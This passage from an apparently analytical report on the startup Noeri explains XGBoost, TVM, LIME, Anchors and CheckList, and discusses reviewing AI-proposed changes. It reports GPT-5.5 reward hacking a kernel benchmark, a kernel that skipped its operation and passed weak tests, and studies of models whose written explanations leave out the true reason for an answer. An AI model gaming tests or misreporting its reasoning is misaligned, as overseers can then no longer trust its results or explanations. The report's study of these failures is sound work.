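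In December 2017, sixteen months after the sale, Apple released Turi Create, a free, open-source program. BigDATAwire's *Apple Releases Turi ML Software as Open Source* (2017) describes it as based on the software Apple had bought. It needed only a few lines of code from users to recommend items, classify images or detect objects, and it chose a suitable recommendation model automatically. It ran on Macs, Linux and Windows, and could handle large data sets on a single machine.

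The release was generous, but it served Apple's purposes. Apple aimed Turi Create at mobile app developers, who could export their finished models to Core ML, Apple's system for running models on its own devices. A bank that had used Turi to detect fraud could still find useful methods in Turi Create. But BigDATAwire's account has nothing about Turi Distributed or Turi Predictive Services, and the 16-month wait was long for a bank that needed a replacement.

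### Guestrin at Apple and his other companies

Little is public about what Guestrin did as a senior director at Apple. Noeri says he "led machine learning and AI at Apple", which could suggest that he ran all such work there, but his title alone does not establish that. Turi Create is the clearest product of those years. His Stanford HAI faculty profile, *Carlos Ernesto Guestrin*, lists it among his team's projects, and he wrote on Twitter that he was proud they had made it open source. BigDATAwire also sees Turi's influence in Core ML, which Apple had introduced six months earlier, but gives no details of who designed what.

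Noeri says it is Guestrin's seventh startup, but the public record accounts for only four, including Noeri and Turi. Zonebourse lists the other two as Flashgroup, a software-tools company that he and Seth Copen Goldstein founded in Pittsburgh in 2010, and Visual Layer, which he founded with Bickson and Amir Alush. Visual Layer is based in Tel Aviv and helps companies manage and select from large collections of images and video, which is related to the research on choosing training data. Noeri does not name the remaining three startups. Zonebourse may not be reliable on the details, since it says Guestrin stepped down as Turi's chief executive in 2013, while GeekWire identified him as chief executive in 2016.

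### What a customer keeps after a sale

Noeri promises to help companies "Build and Own Their AI" in the headline of its launch press release, *Noeri, Founded by Leading Stanford AI Professors, Launches with $110 Million* (2026), and tells customers on its homepage that their AIs will "remain entirely yours". Turi's history is a good reason to ask what customers would keep if Noeri were sold.

A sale of Noeri would be a fairly ordinary outcome. Venture-capital firms have to return money to their own investors, usually by selling a company or listing its shares, and Madrona and NEA have already done this once with Guestrin's company Turi. Madrona's *Our Investment in AI2 Incubator* mentions several Madrona companies that ended up at Apple, including XNOR, which came out of Choi's former employer Ai2 and which Apple bought in early 2020. None of this suggests that the founders plan to sell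 Noeri, and they may well intend to keep it independent. But customers cannot rely on the founders' intentions, which would not bind a new owner unless they were in the contract.

If Noeri were sold, the insurer could easily keep using a claims model built on open weights, as long as it had a copy of the parameters, along with its examples, tests and written instructions. A fine-tuned closed model would stay with its provider, whatever the contract with Noeri says about ownership.

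The learning is most at risk, because the system that proposes the improvements belongs to Noeri, even if everything it produces belongs to the customer. If a buyer shut that system down, the insurer would still own a good claims model, but the model would stop improving. After two years of new kinds of policy and fraud, it might be worth little. A customer who wants both the ownership in premise 5 and the continued learning in premise 3 therefore needs rights to the software that does the learning.

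Noeri could provide this by publishing the core of its software, as Turi did with SFrame. It could also deposit the full code with a third party that would release it to customers if the service ended, or give customers a permanent licence to run the system themselves. Each option would make Noeri worth less to a buyer, because customers could leave with the product. Before signing, the insurer could test the promise by asking for a trial export, then having its own staff run the claims model and retrain it on a month of new claims without Noeri's help.

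## Boosting and compilers: XGBoost and TVM

XGBoost is the best known of the programs Guestrin helped to create, and anyone can use and change its code. It makes predictions from tables in which each row is a case and each column is a fact about it. An insurer could use it to estimate the cost of a claim from the damaged area, the age of the building and the number of earlier claims. The lead author was Tianqi Chen, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington. Two years later he was also the lead author of TVM, which makes neural networks run faster on a given chip and uses XGBoost to choose which versions of the code to test next. Chen is not on Noeri's founding team.

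### Many small corrections

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether the damage covers more than 20 square metres. Its end points are called leaves, and every case that reaches the same leaf gets the same number. One small tree predicts poorly, so boosting adds up the numbers from many small trees, each built to correct the errors left by those before it.

The statistician Jerome Friedman set out the modern form of the method, gradient boosting, in 2001. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, credit him and his colleagues with the mathematics they build on, and call their own changes to it minor. Their program looks for trees that make this total as small as possible:

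total = Σ *l*(*yᵢ*, *ŷᵢ*) + Σ (γ*T* + ½λ Σ *wⱼ*²)

The first sum covers the rows of the table, and *l* is the penalty for predicting *ŷᵢ* when the true value is *yᵢ*. The second sum covers the trees. *T* is the number of leaves on a tree, and *wⱼ* is the number at leaf *j*, called its weight. The user sets γ, the penalty for each extra leaf, and λ, which controls the penalty for large weights. Without these penalties, the program could keep adding leaves until it had fitted all the noise in the training data.

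To build the next tree, the program computes two figures for each row. The gradient *g* is how fast the penalty rises as the prediction rises, and *h* is how fast *g* itself changes. If the penalty is half the squared error, *g* is simply the prediction minus the true value, and *h* is always 1. Adding *w* to a row's prediction then changes its penalty by *gw* + ½*hw*². (For other penalties this is an approximation.) All the rows at a leaf receive the same *w*, so if *G* and *H* are the sums of *g* and *h* over those rows, the leaf adds this to the total:

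*Gw* + ½(*H* + λ)*w*² + γ

The best weight is the one that makes this smallest:

*w* = −*G*/(*H* + λ)

Putting that weight back in gives −½*G*²/(*H* + λ) + γ. The gain from splitting a leaf in two is the old leaf's value minus the combined value of the two new ones:

gain = ½ × [*G*₁²/(*H*₁ + λ) + *G*₂²/(*H*₂ + λ) − (*G*₁ + *G*₂)²/(*H*₁ + *H*₂ + λ)] − γ

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two sides of the split.

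Suppose three water-damage claims cost $7,000, $6,000 and $2,000, and the damage covered 40, 30 and 10 square metres. The model starts by predicting the average, $5,000, for each. In thousands of dollars, the gradients are −2, −1 and +3, and *h* is 1 for every claim. Let λ be 1. There are two places to cut the list by area. Cutting between 10 and 30 square metres puts the first two claims on one side, with *G* = −3 and *H* = 2, and the third on the other, with *G* = 3 and *H* = 1:

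gain = ½ × [9/3 + 9/2 − 0/4] − γ = 3.75 − γ

Cutting between 30 and 40 gives only 1.67 − γ, so the program makes the first cut if γ is less than 3.75. The leaf weights are 3/3 = 1 for the two larger claims and −3/2 = −1.5 for the small one. The predictions become $6,000, $6,000 and $3,500, and the next tree starts from the remaining errors.

With λ at zero, the tree would have subtracted the full $3,000 from its prediction for the small claim and matched the claim's cost exactly. λ shrinks the tree's corrections, most of all at leaves with few rows, because a single claim is weak evidence about the next one. Users normally also multiply each new tree's weights by a small factor, 0.1 in the paper's tests, to limit the influence of any single tree.

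### Making it fast

Most of what was new in XGBoost was engineering. To find the best cut, a program has to sort every column and check every gap between neighbouring values. Sorting takes the most time, so XGBoost sorts each column once, stores the result and reuses it for every tree. For very large tables, it can limit the search to a smaller set of cuts, spaced so that roughly equal shares of the data fall between them. Rows with a larger *h* count for more in that spacing because they have more influence on the total.

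Real tables also have many gaps. For instance, a claim for a burst pipe has no entry for wind speed. For each question in a tree, XGBoost tries sending all the rows with a missing answer to one side and then to the other, and keeps whichever works better. It otherwise skips the empty entries. On a sample of claims from the insurer Allstate, skipping them made XGBoost more than 50 times faster than a version that processed every entry.

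When the data do not fit in memory, XGBoost stores them on disk in compressed blocks and reads the next block while it processes the current one. Compression made processing about three times faster, and splitting the blocks across two disks doubled that speed. One rented machine with 60 gigabytes of memory could then process 1.7 billion online advertising records.

Chen and Guestrin compared XGBoost with two common programs on a million simulated particle collisions. The task was to pick out the collisions that produced a Higgs boson. The last column shows how often a model ranks a random Higgs collision above a random non-Higgs one, so guessing would score 0.5.

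| Program | Seconds per tree | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.68 | 0.830 |
| scikit-learn | 28.51 | 0.830 |
| R's gbm | 1.03 | 0.622 |

XGBoost was 42 times faster than scikit-learn at the same accuracy. However, scikit-learn's version could use only one of the test machine's 16 processor cores. The extra cores can explain a factor of 16 at most, so better design accounts for a factor of at least 2.6. McSherry and colleagues wanted this kind of check for GraphLab and its rivals, and XGBoost passes it. R's program was nearly as fast as XGBoost because it extends only one branch of each tree, which made it much less accurate.

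In a test on web-search results, XGBoost was three times faster than the best earlier system, though its rankings were very slightly worse. On 32 machines, it finished each round in less than a tenth of the time Spark needed. It could process all 1.7 billion advertising records on four machines, while Spark and another rival, H2O, could not fit them all on 32.

XGBoost's record in competitions did more for its reputation. In 2015, the blog of Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, published 29 solutions from teams that finished in the top three. Seventeen used XGBoost, and eight of those trained no other kind of model. Deep neural networks were the second most common method, used in 11. Contestants choose tools to win, so their choices are better evidence than a test run by a program's own developers, although much of the teams' success came from how they prepared the data.

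### Trees and neural networks today

Boosted trees remained the usual first choice for tabular data for years after that. The main alternative now is the tabular foundation model, a neural network that can make predictions on a new table without being trained on it. The network takes in the rows whose answers are known and predicts the rest in one pass, much as GPT-3 wrote commonsense inferences after seeing ten examples.

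Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, trained such models entirely on synthetic tables. Co-author Jure Leskovec worked with Guestrin on detecting outbreaks. For each table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, generates columns from it, and adds noise and missing values. A small group of decision trees rejects tables with nothing to learn, and the model is trained to predict one column from the others in the rest. The largest model has only 214 million parameters and was trained on more than 100 million tables.

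In June 2025, *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 real tables, found that neural networks matched or beat boosted trees, and that foundation models did too on small tables. By October 2026, the best tuned trees on the same benchmark were more than 300 Elo points behind even the smallest Kumo model, which has 27 million parameters. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 300-point lead means winning about 85% of the time.

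TabArena tests models on rows picked at random from the same table as the training rows, which is often too easy. An insurer looking for fraud among its old claims can test a model this way. If it wants to stop fraud next month, it should test on claims newer than the training data, and if it is expanding into a new region, it should test on a region the model has never seen. *Beyond IID* (2026) covers all three situations with 142 datasets, some with a million rows. Foundation models clearly won on half the datasets and tied for first on another fifth. They lost to tuned trees and conventional neural networks on unfamiliar groups, such as a new region, and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. They also seemed weak on data from later dates, mostly because those datasets were large.

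Several of the paper's authors helped build the foundation models it tested or belong to Prior Labs, a company that develops them. That makes the paper's findings against these models more convincing. In September 2026, Prior Labs released a model that narrowed the gaps. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the model's strongest version beat the best conventional model on 79% of the tests in the same benchmark, but that tuned neural networks still did better on unfamiliar groups, later dates and large tables. Two months later, Kumo ranked first overall, with its lowest ranks also on unfamiliar groups and large tables.

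An insurer with ten thousand old claims should probably try a foundation model before XGBoost. For ten million claims, boosted trees and conventional neural networks are still strong candidates, and trees take little compute to run. A foundation model has to consult the training rows, or a processed copy of them, for every prediction, and Kumo's preparation time grows with the square of the number of rows. It may also be possible to combine the two approaches. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) is about distilling foundation models into boosted trees that run on an ordinary processor.

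### TVM: finding fast code by measuring it

A neural network spends most of its time on a few kinds of arithmetic, chiefly multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices. A kernel is a small program that performs one such operation on a chip. Chipmakers employ experts to write fast kernels by hand, but these experts concentrate on popular operations and popular chips. In *TVM*, Chen, Moreau and colleagues (2018) automated this work with a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Guestrin was one of the paper's twelve authors.

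A simple program that multiplies two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices one row at a time has to fetch the same numbers from slow main memory again and again. A program that works on eight-by-eight blocks does the same multiplications but can be much faster, because the blocks are small enough to stay in the chip's fast memory. The block size, the order of the steps and the division of work among the cores are together called a schedule. Following the earlier system Halide, TVM separates the schedule from the description of what to compute. It can also fuse neighbouring operations so that the chip need not store intermediate results, which made the tested operations 1.2 to 2 times faster.

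The best schedule depends on the chip and on the size of the matrices, and there can be billions to choose from. At one second per test, a billion tests would take more than 30 years. TVM therefore learns to predict which schedules will be fast:

1. It picks some schedules at random and times them on the real chip.
2. It trains an XGBoost model on the timings. The model's inputs are features of each program, such as how often it reads each part of memory.
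3. It searches through many more schedules by making small changes, and usually keeps a change only if the model predicts a faster program.
4. It times the most promising schedules on the chip, adds the results to the training data and goes back to step 2.

TVM uses XGBoost as its cost model, which only needs to predict which of two programs will be faster, not their exact running times. Each prediction takes 0.67 milliseconds, thousands of times less than a real measurement. Chen and colleagues also tried a neural network that took the program's structure as direct input. It was about as accurate as XGBoost but took twice as long to make a prediction and much longer to train, so they made XGBoost the default.

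On a powerful Nvidia graphics chip, TVM ran neural networks 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as the leading software of the time. The largest gain was for a game-playing network with an unusual operation that Nvidia's own library handled badly. On a phone graphics chip, TVM was 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as the chip designer's library. The researchers also built an experimental chip and added support for it in about 2,000 lines of code. The chip ran image-processing layers 40 times faster than the ordinary processor next to it, but the whole network gained far less because some of its other steps still had to run on that processor.

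### AI that writes the code itself

TVM can find only the schedules its templates allow, and it may have to repeat a computationally intensive search for each new chip or matrix size. Xing, Zhai and colleagues (2026), including TVM creators Chen and Luis Ceze, point out both limits in *FlashInfer-Bench*. A language model can write a kernel from scratch and may find a design that no template covers, but its code may be wrong. The paper's system therefore tests AI-written kernels on work recorded from running language models, then swaps the fastest correct kernel into the software that serves those models and keeps the original as a fallback.

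Testing such code properly is difficult. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models 250 kernel-writing problems in May 2026 and compared the results with PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. Under the usual rules, the kernels by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of the seven, were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch, but they were only 0.88 times as fast under stricter rules.

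The researchers had turned on a common PyTorch speed setting that the earlier tests had left off, and had tried the kernels on more varied numbers. One operation replaces negative numbers with zero, and GPT-5.5's kernel for it returned its input unchanged. This kernel passed the original test because every number in the test was positive, and it appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch. Researchers call this reward hacking, raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

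Although its average was 0.88, GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on about half of the problems, and a company could keep those kernels and use PyTorch for the rest. Each model also had only five separate attempts at a problem and, unlike an agent, could not time its code and revise it. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists several systems, built with agents or reinforcement learning, that average between 2.7 and 3.6 times PyTorch's speed on 100 of the same problems. These systems had an easier comparison than in the stricter test, and a few huge gains can inflate an average. One system on another chip averages 10.2, but only 2.6 by the geometric mean, which gives extreme values less weight. Even so, AI agents can now do much of the work TVM automated, and they still depend on its cycle of proposing a program, timing it and trying again.

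### What carries over to Noeri

As with GraphLab, any lesson for Noeri's bet is an inference. TVM's cost model is a good example of premise 1, because it does one narrow job as well as a neural network with a fraction of the computation. An insurer could divide its work similarly, using a language model to read the homeowner's letter and a boosted tree to estimate the cost from a table. If Noeri matches each part of a job to the best model for it, some of those models should not be language models.

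Noeri offers each company "specialized AIs from its own data and know-how", and XGBoost similarly trains a new model on each company's table. On small tables, however, a tabular foundation model, which is a single model trained on synthetic data, now usually does better. That model specialises in tables but serves any company, which suggests that specialising in a type of work may matter more than specialising in one customer. The comparison is weak evidence about large general models, because none of the 11 models in *Beyond IID* is a language model.

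TVM is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it first appears. It showed in 2018 that software could tune other software better than experts had by hand, but it had two big advantages that Noeri will often lack. Its changes to a schedule preserve what the program computes, so a bad choice only wastes time, and it can time the result within seconds. Rewording an instruction to a claims model can change which claims it approves, and the insurer may not learn for months whether those decisions were right.

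In this respect, Noeri's task is closer to writing kernels with language models, where a better score can hide a wrong answer. If the insurer measured only how quickly claims were settled, the tuning software could raise the score by approving doubtful ones. Zhang and colleagues caught the false kernels by testing them on unexpected inputs. The insurer could likewise hold back some old claims, including rare and disputed ones, and reject any change that handles them badly.

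## Explaining and testing a model so that a person can judge it

Testing a new model on old claims held back for that purpose can show that it handles floods badly, but not why. Guestrin worked on the question of why at the University of Washington with Marco Ribeiro, his doctoral student, and Sameer Singh. Their work is useful for examining premise 4, because Dina reports that every change Noeri proposes comes with an explanation and needs a person's approval. Noeri's homepage doesn't describe these explanations, so any link to the methods below is an inference.

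### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one answer at a time. It needs no access to a model's parameters, only the ability to send inputs and read the probabilities that come back. Suppose a claims model gives a homeowner's letter a 90% chance of being a valid claim. LIME then works in six steps:

1. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a letter these are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar pixels.
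2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with some parts removed at random.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the answer.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger if the copy is close to the original.
5. It selects a few parts, perhaps ten words, and fits a simple model that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each one present.
6. It shows the person those parts and their amounts.

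The explanation is the simple model *g* that makes this total smallest:

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the model under examination and *L* measures how badly *g* imitates it near the original input:

*L* = Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

The sum covers the altered copies *z*. The weight π(*z*) is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalizes complexity. In the paper it is zero up to a fixed number of words and infinite beyond that, because an explanation with 500 words would be too long for a person to understand.

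Suppose the letter came on form B7 and contains the word "burst", and we consider only these two features. The insurer's model gives 0.9 with both present, 0.3 without the form number, 0.8 without "burst" and 0.2 without either. A simple model that starts at 0.2, adds 0.6 for the form number and adds 0.1 for "burst" matches all four answers. It shows the insurer that its own model relies mostly on the form number, a shortcut that a good score on last month's claims would hide.

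Real models rarely just add up a fixed amount for each word. If the effect of one word depends heavily on the others, such a sum describes the model poorly even near the original input. LIME can also explain a prediction only in terms of the parts it starts with. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls every sepia-toned photograph retro, which no selection of patches could explain. But when they tested LIME on models simple enough to know which words mattered, it found more than 90% of those words.

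### The husky and the wolf

In the paper's best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the model classified the animal as a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

The participants were graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the model's answers, eight of them correct. In the other two, the model had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the model in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 students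 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

That is a large effect, and the students already knew that models learn shortcuts. But they all saw the explanations second, and no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations. The model was also bad, so trusting it less was always right. The experiment shows that explanations can expose a fault, but not whether they would also have made people trust a good model less.

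Another experiment in the paper is closer to a customer's decision, because participants chose between two models. Both sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One relied on quirks of the dataset, such as the word "Posting" in message headers, and scored 94.0% on the usual test. The other, trained after the researchers had removed many of these clues, scored 88.6%. On ordinary web pages about religion, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%, so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the worse model. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning were good at picking the better one after seeing a few examples with explanations.

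Workers did better when LIME's examples were chosen with the greedy method from Guestrin's sensor work than when they were chosen at random. The method picks each new example to add important words that the earlier ones missed. In another test, workers crossed out words that seemed irrelevant. Three rounds of this took less than 11 minutes in all and produced a model that did much better on the web pages. An experienced claims handler could plausibly do the same for an insurer without knowing how to program.

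### Anchors

LIME doesn't show how far its amounts apply to other letters. If the form number adds 0.6 for this letter, it may add much less for a letter about a stolen bicycle. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, instead gives a rule with explicit limits, such as "if the claim is on form B7 and under $5,000, the model will classify it as valid".

Two numbers describe a rule *r*. Its coverage is the share of inputs to which it applies. Its precision is the probability that the model gives such an input the same answer as it gave the original input *x*:

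precision(*r*) = P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), given that *z* satisfies *r*)

*MAnchors* (2025), which proposes a faster version, restates the goal in exact terms. The program looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that apply to *x* and reach a precision threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ.

The δ is there because the program can only estimate precision from samples. Say the threshold is 95%, and the model gives the same answer on 990 of 1,000 generated claims that fit the rule. A standard formula, the Hoeffding bound, then gives 95% confidence that the true precision is above 95%. With 970 matching answers, the lower limit would be about 93%, so the program would need more samples or a stricter rule. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) describes an early version of the method, in which the program builds the rule one condition at a time, each time adding the one that gives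 the highest precision, and stops once the precision reaches the threshold.

The generated claims deserve some suspicion. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) points out that the standard software for text alters documents differently from the published method, and looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage. A precision of 99% is therefore measured on letters that a program made up, and may not hold for the ones customers send. Precision also measures agreement with the model, not with the truth, so a rule can score perfectly even if the model is often wrong.

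### How explanations mislead

The paper that introduced LIME called it "fairly robust to sampling noise", but later tests found that its explanations can vary between runs. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on the same breast-cancer case, asking for the five most important features each time. Only three features came up consistently, and even their order changed. According to *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024), the amount LIME assigns to a feature can even change sign, so a detail that counts in favour of a claim in one run can count against it in the next, although the model has not changed. Taking more samples helps, but users have to find out by trial how many are enough. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) found that LIME and SHAP, another popular method of this kind, can also explain two almost identical inputs quite differently.

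A dishonest developer can exploit LIME's altered copies, which often look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard, Singh and colleagues built models that detected such copies. One model, using data on real criminal defendants, decided by race. When it detected a copy, it switched to an irrelevant feature, and LIME reported that feature. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. Even if an insurer buys from an honest supplier, a system that learns from which of its proposals people approve could drift towards reassuring explanations without anyone intending it.

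Even an accurate explanation can lead people to trust a wrong answer. When an image model labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, LIME showed that it had relied on the fretboard, and Ribeiro and colleagues remarked that this explanation increases trust in the model. That is reasonable when judging the model as a whole, but not when deciding whether to act on that answer. In 2021, Gagan Bansal, Ribeiro and others gave people AI advice on judging reviews and answering law-school admission questions. The advice improved their accuracy. Adding explanations did not improve it further, but made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

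A language model can also write an explanation of its answer in plain English, which is much easier to read than a list of amounts. But LIME's amounts come from experiments on the model, while a written explanation is just more text from it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

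Another Anthropic group slipped hints about the answers into test questions that year. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may disclose hints more often. But a reviewer can't tell from reading an explanation whether it leaves out the real reason, because it would look equally complete either way.

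### CheckList

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin later turned to a more direct approach, borrowed from software testing. Programmers routinely check a program's behaviour without reading its code, by giving it inputs for which they know what should happen. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this to language models and called the method CheckList. It starts with a table. The rows are abilities that most jobs need, such as handling negation, names, spelling mistakes and the order of events. The columns are three kinds of test:

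- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. A claims model should understand that "the pipe did not burst" reports no burst pipe.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter. Replacing the homeowner's name should leave the decision alone.
- A directional test makes a change that should push the answer one way, if it moves at all. Adding that the policy ended before the storm should not make approval more likely.

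The last two kinds of test can be run without knowing the correct answers, because they compare the model's outputs with each other. An insurer with only 200 annotated claims could therefore run them on its whole archive. Templates produce many test cases from one idea by filling the gaps in a sentence with words from lists.

The researchers tested services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold for judging whether a text is positive or negative, along with RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned on film reviews. These are some of the failure rates, in per cent:

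| What the model should do | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not treat "The food is not poor" as negative | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 2.6 |
| Understand that someone expected an awful flight, but it wasn't | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 7.2 |
| Go by a customer's present opinion, not a past one | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 11.0 |
| Give the same answer for a different place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
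| Not become more positive when someone adds an insult | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 13.2 |

The paper shows the tests that models failed often, so these error rates are not typical. Today's language models would handle most such sentences easily. The failures were surprising at the time because they came from mature commercial products. RoBERTa beat those products on almost every test that did not involve neutral sentences, even though it was trained on film reviews and the test cases were about airlines. This result slightly supports premise 1.

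The tests also found a bias in BERT that an overall score would not have shown. BERT named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time when told that John is not a doctor and Mary is, but failed 3.2% of the time when the sexes were reversed.

Microsoft's own team then spent about five hours with the method. They thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many previously unknown bugs in a product that had already been through many rounds of complaints and fixes. Some of their ideas were new to the researchers, including the observation that "there was no air conditioning" is a complaint even though it has no negative adjective.

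In a more controlled study, 18 people with some experience of language software spent two hours looking for bugs in a model that detects duplicate questions. Six people without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing. Six who had a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and six who also had templates found 6.2. The groups were small and the participants rated the bugs themselves, though a newcomer's ratings gave nearly the same totals. Most of the benefit came from the list, which takes almost no effort to provide, so Noeri could give its customers a similar one.

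A model that passes the tests may still fail in cases no one thought to test. Ribeiro and colleagues make this point about the commercial services, which passed a few very simple fairness checks that proved little. The tests also become less useful if the system proposing changes can see them, because it may learn to pass them without otherwise improving.

### Explaining an answer and justifying a change

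LIME and Anchors explain why a model gave a certain answer. A manager deciding whether to replace the claims model needs to know whether the new one will do the job better. Even a perfect explanation of how the new model judged one burst-pipe claim would barely help. The manager should reject the new model if it makes worse decisions, however clearly they are explained, and could reasonably approve it even if nobody could explain it, given good enough evidence of its performance.

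To justify a change, someone has to compare the two versions. Suppose the insurer runs both models on 1,000 old claims that neither learned from, and they agree on 960. The manager can set those aside, because any mistakes among them are common to both models. Staff then examine the other 40 and find that the new model was right on 28 and the old one on 12. The new model gets 16 more claims right, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. But if all 12 of its new mistakes are flood claims that it wrongly rejected, the manager may still refuse the change, or keep the old model for floods. LIME can help here because it may show which parts of those 12 letters led the new model to reject the claims.

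Noeri mainly needs a justification, the second kind of account. Every kind of change it proposes requires the same comparison of results before and after. The measurements Noeri promises on the customer's own traffic are a better basis for approval than any explanation, provided the customer decides what to measure. The written explanation can still help if it makes testable statements, such as "this wording should reduce wrongly rejected flood claims" rather than "this wording is clearer".

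### Reviewing changes in volume

If the insurer receives 200 proposals a month and spends half an hour on each, review takes 100 hours, well over half of one person's job. Software companies already have this problem with code that AI writes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, while the changes people submitted roughly doubled in length. Agents caused more than 80% of that growth, and the share of changes that got a timely review fell. Engineers at Salesforce say that when a thorough review takes more effort than it seems to be worth, reviewers approve changes they don't fully understand. The engineers blame the system for this rather than the reviewers.

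Meta responded by no longer asking people to review every code change. Its system, RADAR, estimates how risky each change is, then uses a language model and automatic checks to review the safer ones. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use. Developers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. These figures suggest that a program can sort safe changes from risky ones fairly well. They provide little evidence about whether RADAR reviews as carefully as a person would, because it picks changes that already look safe.

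Anthropic's Claude Code team, whose coding agent writes about 90% of its own code, does something similar. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes AI reviewers that look for bugs, others that check those findings, and a classifier that decides whether no one, one person or two people must approve a change. From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%, so the number of reversals may have stayed about the same. At Imprint, a credit-card company, the average engineer ships four times as many changes as two years ago, and *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026) reports that incidents fell 42% from one half-year to the next.

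None of these is a controlled experiment, and Anthropic sells the tool it praises. But three companies found that they could handle many more changes without more failures, and at least two of them did it by having people read less. This helps the case for Noeri's product but complicates its comparison with code review, since the companies with the most AI-written code are moving away from having a person approve every change. They also lose some of the understanding of their own systems that review provides. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in mind. An insurer that had to defend its decisions to a regulator might find that hard to accept.

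Software teams can also undo most mistakes quickly. Wang describes releasing features to Anthropic's own staff first and switching them off if they fail. The insurer could restore its old claims model just as fast, but by then homeowners would have received rejection letters, and some would never appeal. For a change that affects who gets paid, the insurer would do better to run the new model beside the old one for a month without acting on the new model's answers, and have a person read the cases where the two models disagree. It could let a program approve a change that only lowers the cost of making the same decisions.

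## Learning after deployment

A claims model that passes a month's trial can still go out of date if builders raise their prices or the insurer starts selling a new kind of policy. According to premise 3, a deployed system can keep up by continuing to learn, without losing what it learned before. Noeri says it works on "learning at test time and from rich feedback". Guestrin has published research on both subjects, much of it with Choi.

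### What counts as continual learning

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to study continual learning. As the data gradually change, researchers update the model on the newest data at each stage, then test it on all the data so far. For example, an insurer could update its claims model every month and test it on that month's claims and all earlier ones. A model that handled this month's hail damage well but had become worse at last winter's burst pipes would do badly on this test.

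Giving a model notes, by contrast, leaves its parameters unchanged. If roofers raise their prices, the insurer can add a line about it to the model's instructions, or show the model last month's decisions along with each new claim. Notes are easy to read and delete, but the model has to process them again for every claim and can take in only so much text at once.

Periodic retraining changes the parameters. Once a year, say, an insurer's staff gather the latest claims, train a new version of the model, test it and release it. The model stays the same between releases. This differs from continual learning mainly in how often the model is updated, since retraining every night would be very close to continual learning.

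Recursive self-improvement is a much bigger idea, in which AI builds its own successors, each better than the last at building the next, so that progress could keep speeding up. Although Noeri offers customers a "self-improvement loop" on its homepage, and Wheatley's headline uses the word "self-improve", the product Noeri has described improves a customer's system at the customer's own work. A claims model that learns to recognise hail damage, for example, gets better at sorting claims, not at designing AI. Noeri's research on automating "the craft of building AI" comes closer to recursive self-improvement, because a program that tunes other systems could in principle tune itself.

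### Training while reading

In test-time training, part of the model takes a small training step on each new piece of input while it is working on that input. The rule is

*Wₜ* = *Wₜ₋₁* − η × ∇ℓ(*Wₜ₋₁*; *xₜ*)

*W* stands for the parameters that change, *xₜ* is the latest piece of input, and ℓ is a penalty for predicting or reconstructing it badly. The gradient ∇ℓ shows how the penalty would change with each parameter, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

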